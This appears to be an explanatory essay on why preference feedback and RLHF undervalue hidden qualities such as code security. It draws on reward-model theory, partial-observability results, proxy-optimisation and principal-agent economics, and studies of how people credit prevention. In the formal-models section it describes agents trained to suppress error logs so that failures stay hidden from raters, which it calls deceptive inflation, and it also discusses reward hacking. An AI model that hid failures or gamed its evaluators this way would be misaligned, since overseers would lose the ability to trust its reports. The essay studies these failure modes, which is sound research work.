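# Why preference feedback undervalues qualities whose benefits never become visible

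## Preference feedback and three ways a quality can be invisible

Companies that build AI models train them partly on preference feedback, which means judgements of which of two or more outputs is better. The raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users, and they usually judge an output soon after it appears. This works fairly well for qualities a person can see straight away. It may work less well for qualities like security, robustness and maintainability, because much of their benefit is that things don't go wrong later, which a rater can't see when choosing between outputs.

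Suppose two models each write a login page for the same request. Both pages admit registered users and reject wrong passwords, and a person trying them for five minutes would find no difference. But one page inserts whatever the visitor types directly into the command it sends to the database. If an attacker types `tom' or '1'='1` in the username box, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition holds for every row of the table, and with longer inputs like this the attacker can read the rest of the database. The other page uses a parameterized query, which sends the command and the typed text separately, so the database searches for a user with that exact name and finds nobody. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a web security non-profit, explains both methods with nearly this example.

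The flaw, called SQL injection, is common. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second, up from third the year before. The US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI pointed out in CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* that manufacturers still ship products with it, two decades after the flaw and its remedies became common knowledge. Sites made with the AI app builder Lovable had a different flaw with a similar result. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, outsiders could read or write the sites' database tables without logging in. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Customers would then have to notice such flaws themselves, and they may well be using the tool because they can't program.

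### From a choice to a trained model

*WebDev Arena*, run by the AI-ranking website LMArena, closely resembles the comparison of the two login pages. A user types a request, two models each build a web app, and the user tries both and votes for the better one. WebDev Arena collected over 80,000 of these votes after its launch in December 2024. LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes a later version, in which evaluators compare the apps on functionality, usability, fidelity, design, taste and aesthetics. The list doesn't include security or maintainability. LMArena tells its users that their preferences have already changed how labs train models.

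To turn votes into scores, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains, LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Developers use the same formula for training. Each output has a score $r$, and the probability that a rater picks A over B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

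With equal scores, A wins half the time. A lead of one point gives A about 73% of the votes, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change A's share of the votes.

The formula doesn't specify what the score consists of. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, the score represents whichever features of an answer the annotator happens to use to judge it. So if no annotator looks at the database query, the query isn't part of the score. Annotators also sometimes judge by the wrong features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and warns that an annotator may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

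Raters can't score every answer that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and feed it pairs of answers to a prompt $x$ in which a rater chose one answer, $y_c$, and rejected the other, $y_r$. Training then lowers the loss

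$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model only has to get the ranking right.

Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Third, they have the language model generate answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the compared pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected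 ones.

Lambert notes that the "chosen" answer in a pair is often just better than the alternative shown, not correct. If both login pages have the security hole, one of them still enters the data as the chosen answer.

RLHF is also only one part of how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as another part, where an automatic check of correctness decides the reward. And in most of the popular open preference datasets, a language model known as an AI judge, not a person, makes the comparisons. So when a coding model writes insecure code, preference feedback is one of several possible causes.

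### Why the quality stays out of sight

A latent quality is a property that matters to the user but doesn't show when someone inspects the output or uses it briefly. Visible functionality is whatever a rater can confirm on the spot, such as whether the page loads and lets the right person in. What a rater can confirm depends partly on the set-up. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), an add-on for a code editor, programmers see two suggested completions and accept one, which counts as a vote. They judge by reading quickly in the middle of other work. *BigCodeArena* (2025) runs the code and shows people the result, and it gathered more than 14,000 conversations that way in five months. Running the code exposes a crash that a reader might have missed, but it doesn't help people judge the database query, because both login pages run perfectly.

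Sometimes the rater lacks the skill or the time. The vulnerable query is visible in the code, and a security engineer would probably spot it in seconds, but most raters aren't security engineers. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave developers pairs of code in which one version had a flaw and the other fixed it. A static analyser, a program that looks for known faults in code without running it, had found the flaws and confirmed the fixes. Three developers judged each pair, at about nine minutes apiece, and for 73.9% of the pairs the verdict was that both versions were equally secure. The scoring implies that when the developers did name a winner, they were right about 87% of the time, so their difficulty was mostly in seeing any difference.

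Robustness, a program's ability to cope with unusual input or failing equipment, often belongs here too. A script that imports a spreadsheet may work on the rater's twenty tidy rows but crash on a file with a missing date. The rater could find that out, but would have to think of testing such a file and spend another ten minutes doing it.

Other qualities have benefits that come later. The clearest case is maintainability, the ease with which somebody can change the code afterwards. Suppose one version of a shop's software stores the sales tax rate in a single place and another repeats it in fourteen places. Both compute the same prices until the rate changes, maybe a year later. Updating the first version then takes a programmer a minute, while the programmer updating the second needs an afternoon and misses two of the fourteen places. An expert who reads the code could predict this, but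 nobody can observe it yet when they vote on which version is better.

The hardest case is a benefit that consists of a harm that never occurs, because waiting doesn't help much. After five years, the owner of the safe login page will see only that nothing happened, and the owner of the vulnerable page will often see the same, because nobody attacked it. If one vulnerable page in a hundred were broken into within a year, ninety-nine of every hundred owners would still have no complaint at the end of it. The benefits of robustness are partly invisible for the same reason. A payment form that ignores a second click saves the customer from a double charge, and the customer never finds out.

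The three reasons overlap, and security is affected by all of them, but they need different remedies. A better-trained rater or a good tool can catch the flaw in the query. An evaluation a year later can reveal the fourteen copies of the tax rate. Seeing what the safe login page prevented requires attacking both pages, or at least simulating the attacks. The formal literature treats all three as partial observability, meaning that a rater sees only part of what the model did or caused. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this condition mathematically.

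### Detection, weighting and training

The claim that preference feedback undervalues security may mean that raters fail to detect it, so they can't tell which of two pages is safer even when asked directly. It may instead mean that raters underweight security, choosing the page with the nicer layout even when they know the other is safer. A stronger claim is that training on these judgements makes the model write less secure code than it did before. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

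Researchers can test detection fairly simply by asking raters about the quality by name and comparing their answers with a known truth. To test weighting, they have to tell raters about the flaw, or pick raters who can see it, and check whether their choices change. This is harder because judging that raters give a quality "too little weight" requires a standard for how much it should get. Someone who wants a mock-up for a meeting tomorrow doesn't need a hardened login page, so picking the prettier one isn't a mistake. Testing the claim about training requires measuring the model's output before and after training with everything else fixed, which few outsiders can do with a commercial model.

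A side experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a judge can detect a quality without giving it full weight, though in models and not in people. They trained language models to pick the better of two pieces of code. When the prompt named security as the criterion, one model picked the secure version in 95% of the pairs and another in 92%. When the criterion was left blank, the figures fell to 83% and 74%. Only the prompt had changed, so the models could evidently still tell the versions apart. The size of the drop may partly reflect the unfamiliar prompt, because the training examples had always included a criterion. A general criterion that didn't single out security brought both models back to about 92%.

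### No weight and negative weight

Even if raters miss every security flaw, training could leave the security of a model's code unchanged. The effect depends on whether raters ignore security or unintentionally vote against it. OWASP describes parameterized queries as simple to write and easier to understand than queries built by pasting in user input, so a login page that uses them has no visible drawback. Raters who can't see the difference score the safe and unsafe pages the same, so their votes split evenly and give security zero weight.

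What training then does follows from a result that Lambert derives. If the starting model gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives it a probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on drifting. Two answers with equal rewards keep their old odds. Suppose the model can write only these two pages, and wrote the safe one 60% of the time before training. It will write it 60% of the time afterwards. Preference feedback has done no damage here, but it hasn't repaired the other 40% either.

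Now suppose that the safe version adds a step, such as a code sent to the user's phone, and that raters take off one point for the nuisance, so it wins only 27% of its comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds of the safe version shrink by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its share falls from 60% to about 17%. The numbers are illustrative, but the direction of the change follows from the formula. The raters meant to penalize the extra step and may not have known that it protected anything.

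Visible drawbacks of this kind are easy to find. Strict input checks reject some things that users type, and a model that tests its own work takes longer to answer. *Copilot Arena* reports that users accept fewer completions as latency, the wait for a suggestion, goes up. This penalty applies whatever the model does with the extra time. The effect of length is less clear. Code that handles errors properly tends to be longer, which a user in a hurry may dislike, but Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data, so the extra lines might win votes in some settings.

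## What formal models predict when raters see only part of the result

Some invented numbers can illustrate the problem with the two login pages. Suppose the secure page deserves 6 points for what a rater can see and 5 for its security, for a total of 11. The insecure page has a slightly nicer layout, so it deserves 7 points for what a rater can see and none for security. A rater who knew all of this would score the secure page four points higher and, under the Bradley-Terry formula, pick it 98% of the time.

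Now suppose a rater can't tell which page is secure. If the rater assumes that any login page has a 60% chance of being secure, they might credit both pages with 60% of the 5 points for security, which is 3. The secure page then scores 9 and the insecure page 10, so the rater picks the insecure page 73% of the time.

The rater's level of trust doesn't change the result. Someone who thinks most AI-written pages are insecure might credit each page with only 1 point, but the totals would then be 7 and 8, which gives the same 73%. A general warning about insecure code therefore wouldn't change the vote unless it made raters check the code or look for signs of security.

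A reward model trained on many such votes learns to ignore security. Suppose it scores pages with the formula

$$r = a \times \text{visible merit} + b \times \text{security}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weights that training has to find. The reward model reads the code, so it could learn to reward parameterized queries. But the rater's credit for security is the same for every page and cancels out of every comparison, which means that visible merit alone explains the votes. The best fit is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Collecting more votes only makes the developers surer of the wrong weight. If training then pushes the model to write whichever page scores higher, users get a page worth 7 points when they could have had one worth 11.

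### From beliefs to a learned reward

Lang and colleagues generalise this calculation to models that take many steps, some of which the rater never sees. The model's policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do next, produces a sequence of events $\vec{s}$ with a true value $G(\vec{s})$, which they call the return. The rater sees only some observations $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$, such as a log file. Several sequences could lie behind the same log, so the rater holds a belief $B$ that gives each of them a probability, and judges the log by the average return across them:

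$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B\big(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s})\big)\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

The insecure login page has a true return of 7 and an observed return $G_{\text{obs}}$ of 10. The secure page has a true return of 11 and an observed return of 9.

Raters vote according to the observed return $G_{\text{obs}}$, but standard RLHF is designed as if they had seen everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of the true return $G$. Lang and colleagues write $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for a policy's average true and observed returns. They show that RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, as long as the same events always produce the same observations.

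They describe such a policy's failures in terms of two kinds of rater error. Overestimation error is the average amount by which a policy's results look better than they are, and underestimation error is the average amount by which they look worse. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has more overestimation error and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation error than the truly best policy but a lower true return, typically because it gave up something useful to make its good results visible to the rater.

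Their main theorem is that if RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, overestimation error minus underestimation error equals $J_{\text{obs}} - J$. If a policy looks at least as good as the best one but is really worse, its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger, so it must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error or both. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate this as an inequality in which the rater's errors must favour the worse policy by at least as much as it loses in true return. In the login page example, the rater overrates the insecure page by 3 points and underrates the secure one by 2, so the errors favour the insecure page by 5 points, which is more than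 the true loss of 4.

The theorem assumes that RLHF has picked a worse policy, so developers can use it to predict what kind of failure will occur but not how often. It also assumes that raters weigh the possibilities consistently and vote according to the logistic formula, which Lang and colleagues call optimistic. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same votes.

The terms "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification" also imply more than their definitions require. Deceptive inflation does not require an intent to deceive. The insecure login page counts as overjustification too, even though it shows the rater nothing extra, because switching to it removes the 2 points by which the rater underrated the secure page.

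The theory fits delayed harm less well. *RLHS* (2025), a paper about showing raters simulated consequences before they judge, points out that Lang and colleagues count only what the user gains or loses during the interaction. They would not count harm that an error in the shop's tax rates caused a year later.

### Hidden failures and advertised successes

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an AI agent that installs software. The user wants a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, so that any failure appears in the log, or it can add an instruction that discards error messages. The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$ points because the user would resent it.

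If the log mentions only the driver, the rater has to guess whether the agent stopped there or tried CUDA and hid the failure. Call the probability of a hidden failure, in the rater's opinion, $p$. The silent log then looks worth $1 - p(5 + r)$ points, while a log with a visible failure is worth $-4$. Hiding failures pays whenever

$$p < \frac{5}{5 + r}$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 83%, so a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure would still train the agent to hide failures. This happens because an admitted failure is certain to look bad, while a silent log leaves some chance that nothing went wrong.

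A more suspicious rater fixes this but can cause the opposite error, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA has a 10% chance of installing successfully, so the agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the resulting log at $-4.4$. RLHF then reinforces trying CUDA openly, although this is worth $-2.5$ points on average, because when the installation visibly fails, the rater can at least see that the agent hid nothing.

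Their second task is closer to the problem with security, because a success doesn't show in the log by default. The agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy's installer normally reports only errors, so after a successful installation the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. The agent can switch on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the user dislikes the long log, which takes away 1 point. A working NumPy adds 5 points and a failed attempt takes away 1. With a 50% chance of success, trying with the default log is worth 2 points more on average than not trying.

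A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success trains the agent to skip NumPy, because the agent gets the credit anyway and avoids the risk of a visible error. The user loses 2 points on average because of this misplaced trust. A rater who gives silence only a 10% chance of meaning success does less damage in this example. That rater trains the agent to install NumPy with the detailed log, and the user loses half a point because the log is wasteful.

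The same choice arises with the login pages. Suppose the secure page could carry a test report that proves its security but adds clutter, which takes $c$ points off the page's value. The rater credits the page with the full 5 points for security, so it looks worth $11 - c$ and beats the insecure page's 10 points if $c$ is less than 1. The user loses a little to clutter but gets a secure page. If the rater credits unproven pages with 4 points for security, the insecure page looks worth 11, and a secure page with a cluttering report can't beat it. If the rater credits them with only 1, the insecure page looks worth 8, and the secure page would win even if the report took off nearly 3 points. More suspicious raters therefore get more proof and more clutter. This all depends on the report being hard to fake, because if insecure pages could carry it too, raters would soon have no reason to believe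 it.

Raters cannot always avoid both errors by changing how they vote. Lang and colleagues give an example with three options in which no voting rule works. Two options look identical, but when the agent attempts the better one, it sometimes visibly turns into the third. If raters favour the shared look, RLHF picks the worse option because it produces that look every time, and if they favour the third option, RLHF picks that. Strict security checks could create a similar situation, where a secure page looks just like an insecure one except when it occasionally turns away a genuine customer.

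These are all toy examples, on paper or in simulation, but Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which training on the judgements of people with limited time produced misleading behaviour.

### Correcting for the blind spot

Developers who know what raters miss could try to correct for it. They could program the learning algorithm with the assumption that the rater gives every login page a 60% chance of being secure, and have it infer which true values would produce the votes. Lang and colleagues prove that this method recovers the true return in some cases but cannot in others, even with unlimited votes and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs.

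The difficulty is that votes only carry information about observed returns. Any two sets of true returns that lead to the same observed returns, give or take a constant, also lead to the same votes. The candidates that fit the votes are

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change in the returns that meets two conditions. It must average out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees ($\ker \mathbf{B}$), and it must be possible to produce it by changing the values of individual states ($\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$). Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. If the only one is zero, the votes determine the true return up to the constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

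With the login pages, the correction fails if raters never see a page whose security they can judge. Security could be worth 5 points, 50 points or minus 5, and the votes would be the same, because both pages get 60% of that value and the equal amounts cancel. Similarly, in the CUDA task, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the votes reflect only an average of the values of those two outcomes. The algorithm might wrongly assign a higher value to success with suppressed errors and train the agent to suppress them.

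The correction works for NumPy. Votes on other logs determine the value of stopping after Python. The rater treats a silent log as a known mixture of stopping and quiet success, so subtracting the contribution of stopping gives the value of quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on these two tasks, which are simulated worlds with a handful of states, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they gave to the algorithm. They trained reward models on the rater's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of event sequences, then computed the best policy for each reward model. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings they report, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. The corrected version failed on the CUDA task, where the ambiguity remained. One of its successes was on the same task with the same ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck.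 The theory explains the other two.

Developers would have to estimate a real rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. But they concede that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe the rater's beliefs in terms of a few features that matter to the rater. This approach also covers raters who see the whole output but can't judge it, as is usual with insecure code.

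In one formal example, code has four features: vulnerability, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator looks at four pieces of code and misses the vulnerability in one of them. The feedback then leaves the value of vulnerabilities undetermined and is even consistent with a reward that favors them. If the evaluator also sees a single piece of code and notices its vulnerability, this removes the ambiguity, and the algorithm can infer the right value despite the earlier mistake.

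Requiring one noticed flaw seems undemanding, but the algorithm also has to know which flaws the evaluator missed. A developer whose tool could find those flaws could instead add its results to the reward. Li and colleagues object more generally that someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that such lists don't carry over to agents' open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré suggest having large AI models supply the features and beliefs, but present this as a preliminary proposal.

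### Goals that leave something out

Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best possible one, so their theorem doesn't establish that training made anything worse. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) compare the outcome with the starting point. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and a robot optimises a proxy goal that includes only some of them. If the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because the robot can lower any that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

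Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 points each, or 20 in total. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, the robot ends with about 7.1 points for each of those two and none for diversity or well-being, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, the true value rises at first and later falls below where it started, so someone who checked early would conclude that the proxy was working.

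Their strongest result is that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. This result requires several conditions. Once resources run out, more of one attribute must mean less of another, and the robot must increase the proxy as far as possible. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, under a suitable form of diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low.

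Security probably meets the last condition, since a page that leaks the whole customer database can be much worse than no page. RLHF fits the condition about pushing as far as possible less well, because its penalty for drifting keeps the model near its starting point. So the result is best read as a warning about what happens as developers optimise harder against the same votes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the robot keeps all the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. The drift penalty in RLHF is a crude version of this, as it resists all change and doesn't protect security in particular. The other remedy is to regularly replace the proxy with one that covers whatever the person now cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't waste resources. Developers do collect new votes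 as their models change, but the paper assumes the person can see the state of every attribute before choosing the next proxy. Collecting more votes doesn't make security visible to raters who couldn't see it before.

### Paying only for measured work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a similar problem in employment in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They consider whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss things like curiosity and creative thinking. A bonus for scores makes teachers work harder on what the tests cover and may draw their time away from everything else.

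Whether it does depends on how the two kinds of work interact. Let $B_1$ be the value to the school of slightly more effort on tested skills and $B_2$ the same for untested skills. $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly for the teacher, and $C_{22}$ how quickly the untested work gets harder as the teacher does more of it. If the school can't measure the untested work at all and the teacher does some of both, the best bonus for test scores has the same sign as

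$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

When the two kinds of work compete for the teacher's time, $C_{12}$ is positive and the school should pay a smaller bonus, or possibly none. When doing one kind makes the other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the bonus should be larger, because it encourages both.

In a more extreme case, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's attention to detail. The homeowner should pay a fixed fee if the job is worthless without that attention, the contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome, and the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed. This result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

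The closest thing to a smaller bonus in RLHF is a larger $\beta$, which strengthens the penalty on drifting. In the earlier example of the extra login step, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 would leave the safe page with a share of about 48% instead of 17%. But a larger $\beta$ also shrinks every visible improvement the developers wanted.

A model isn't an employee who gets tired or wants a safe income, so the economic result doesn't transfer automatically. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt it by assuming that a model divides a limited budget, such as computation, between several qualities. The evaluation covers only some of these. They assume that the model behaves as if it gave quality $i$ the weight

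$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

where $w_i$ is what the quality is really worth, $r_i$ is what the evaluation pays for it, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. They prove that qualities outside the evaluation never get more than their ideal share of effort, and usually get less.

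Suppose layout and security are equally valuable, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each gets half the effort. If the evaluation gives full credit for layout and none for security, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, security gets only 20%. The total value falls by just 5%, because the extra work on layout also adds value. At $\lambda = 0.8$, security gets about 4% of the effort and the total value falls by 17%. The loss would be larger if security were worth more than layout, or if a page without it were useless.

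Wang and Huang call this distortion inevitable, which is a slight overstatement. The model puts less effort into security than would be ideal, but it could still write more secure code than it did before training. The argument also depends on every quality drawing on the same limited supply of effort, which isn't always true of security.

They also argue that evaluation falls further behind as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking, and ten tools make 45 pairs. That seems right if evaluators have to check each interaction separately, but a single test of the finished program can cover many interactions at once.

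### When the models predict no harm

A rater's mistake does damage only if it changes which policy RLHF selects. For example, if raters overrated two login pages by the same amount, they would still rank them correctly. Lang and colleagues construct a case where RLHF selects a policy that looks better than it is but is still the best available.

Hidden and visible quality may also rise together. Suppose careful work improves both security and layout, so the secure page also has the better layout and scores 8 points for what a rater can see. It would then win most of its votes, and training would make the model's pages more secure even though the reward model gives security no weight. This corresponds to the teacher for whom one kind of work makes the other easier. But training rewards better layout however the model achieves it, so if the model finds a way to improve layout without the careful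 work, security stops improving.

Hidden qualities that don't reduce any visible quality, like the parameterized query, should also be about as common after training as before. The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Wang and Huang don't apply to them, because both assume a tradeoff between hidden and visible qualities.

The last exception is a rater who knows exactly how a policy behaves, understands its environment and reasons perfectly about probabilities. Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ then equals $J$. Such a rater still misjudges individual outputs, but the errors average out to zero. They call this case unrealistic, though a rough version is possible when people compare two different models. If an audit had found that one model nearly always writes secure login pages and the other almost never does, a rater could give the first model's pages about 5 points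 and the second's about 0 without reading any code. The same knowledge wouldn't help a rater choose between two pages by the same model, a common comparison in RLHF. If that model writes secure pages 60% of the time, both pages get 3 points again.

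## How people credit prevention in elections, workplaces and repeated choices

In the formal models, raters who can't see whether a page is secure still give security its correct average value, but real people may not. Most of the evidence on how people credit prevention comes from studies of voters, of managers, and of students choosing between gambles, and only some of it applies to raters of AI output.

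### Disaster spending and votes

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how American voters responded to federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They used county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 to check whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more money. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

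Raising disaster relief spending in a county from 1 dollar to 10 dollars per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, at roughly 27,000 dollars per additional vote. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced disaster damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged 47 billion dollars per cycle, and preparedness cost 670 million over two cycles. In millions of dollars, the damage avoided per dollar spent is

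$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.105 \times 47{,}000}{0.01 \times 670} \approx 7.37$$

That figure covers a single election cycle. If later cycles are included, the estimated total saving is about 15 dollars, after allowing for interest and wear. These are averages, and the next dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first. Still, the government spent about 3 billion dollars a year on relief and only 195 million on preparedness.

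When Healy and Malhotra separated disaster relief by recipient, they found that only direct payments to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, won votes. Relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, won none, although people can see that work. Nearly all preparedness spending is shared too, so voters may ignore it because it doesn't pay them directly, rather than because they can't see the damage it prevents. Raters don't receive payments from a model, so this part of the result doesn't apply to them.

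Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, raise a different objection, that voters may want prevention but never hear about it. In a 2021 survey, they explained the difference between prevention and relief to 2,932 American adults and asked which should take priority; 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had or hadn't raised spending on one of the two, and the survey mentioned that higher taxes and cuts to other programmes paid for the increases. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

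Respondents give up nothing by favouring prevention in a questionnaire, so these figures may be too high. But 30% of respondents brought up prevention before the survey had mentioned it, almost as many as the 33% who brought up relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that voters approved 82% of 11 state referendums devoted to disaster preparedness, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. The sample is small, however, and some of these votes followed a recent disaster. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that attributes opposition to such spending to missing information and misconceptions rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

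If this is right, voters' main problem is noticing prevention, not giving it enough weight. Raters might then reward the secure login page, but someone would have to tell them which page it was, much as the survey informed its respondents. Few voters ever inspect a levee, whereas raters have the preventive work in front of them. Even so, the developers in Liu and colleagues' test usually missed it.

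### Rewarding the people who fix crises

Repenning and Sterman (2001) found that managers are often no better than voters at crediting prevention, even though they watch the same factory for years and have to deal with its breakdowns. The title of their paper, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, comes from an engineer at a car company. The paper draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, cars and telecommunications, and attributes the neglect mainly to delays.

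A factory that skips maintenance can run its machines for longer today, and most of them won't break down today. Its output rises at first and falls later. If it does more maintenance, it has to stop working machines, so output falls first and rises later. In Repenning and Sterman's software example, an engineer skips the documentation to finish on time. This slows her down weeks or months later, when she returns to fix bugs. A rater who judges her program on the day she delivers it sees only the time she saved.

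Watching for longer doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In another of their examples, a manager wants six more hours of production per worker each week and pressures everyone to deliver them. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and the other four by cutting training and improvement work. The manager sees only the six extra hours, so the pressure seems to have worked three times as well as it did. When performance drops months later, the manager blames lazy workers and adds more pressure. Meanwhile, the company promotes people who rescue failing projects, and those people tend to promote others like themselves.

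Users could make the same mistake if developers asked them about an app after a year. They would remember the crashes but might blame their internet connection or themselves. Late feedback is most useful when someone can also trace the failure to its cause.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but had 10–15% less uptime. A team there built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw the delayed effects of their maintenance decisions within hours. At the plants that adopted the programme, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Plants weren't assigned to the programme at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Repenning and Sterman don't measure how often companies reward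 prevention, so their cases are better evidence of how neglect arises than of how common it is.

Voters and managers judge people, often over years, and can form a view of their general competence, whereas a rater usually judges one piece of work within minutes. Office politics and promotions therefore don't affect the rating, but the rater also can't see any later decline.

### Learning about rare failures by trying things

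The results on rare events carry over more directly, because they depend partly on simple probability. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

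One pair offered either 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points, which is worth 3.2 points on average. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who pressed the buttons. When another gamble offered a 2.5% chance of 32 points, 64% of the students who read the odds took it, compared with only 12% of those who pressed the buttons. In both cases, the students who pressed the buttons acted as if the rare result, whether good or bad, mattered less than its odds implied.

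Many of them had hardly seen it. They typically pressed about 15 times in total, or around seven times per button, and 78% met the rare result less often than its odds would suggest. This can happen without any error of reasoning. If an app fails in 1% of uses, the chance of using it 20 times without seeing a failure is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

So 82% of the people who try the app 20 times see no failures, just as they would with an app that never fails. The other 18% see at least one, which suggests a failure rate of 5% or more. The average of everyone's observed failure rates is correct, but most people see too few failures and a minority see far too many.

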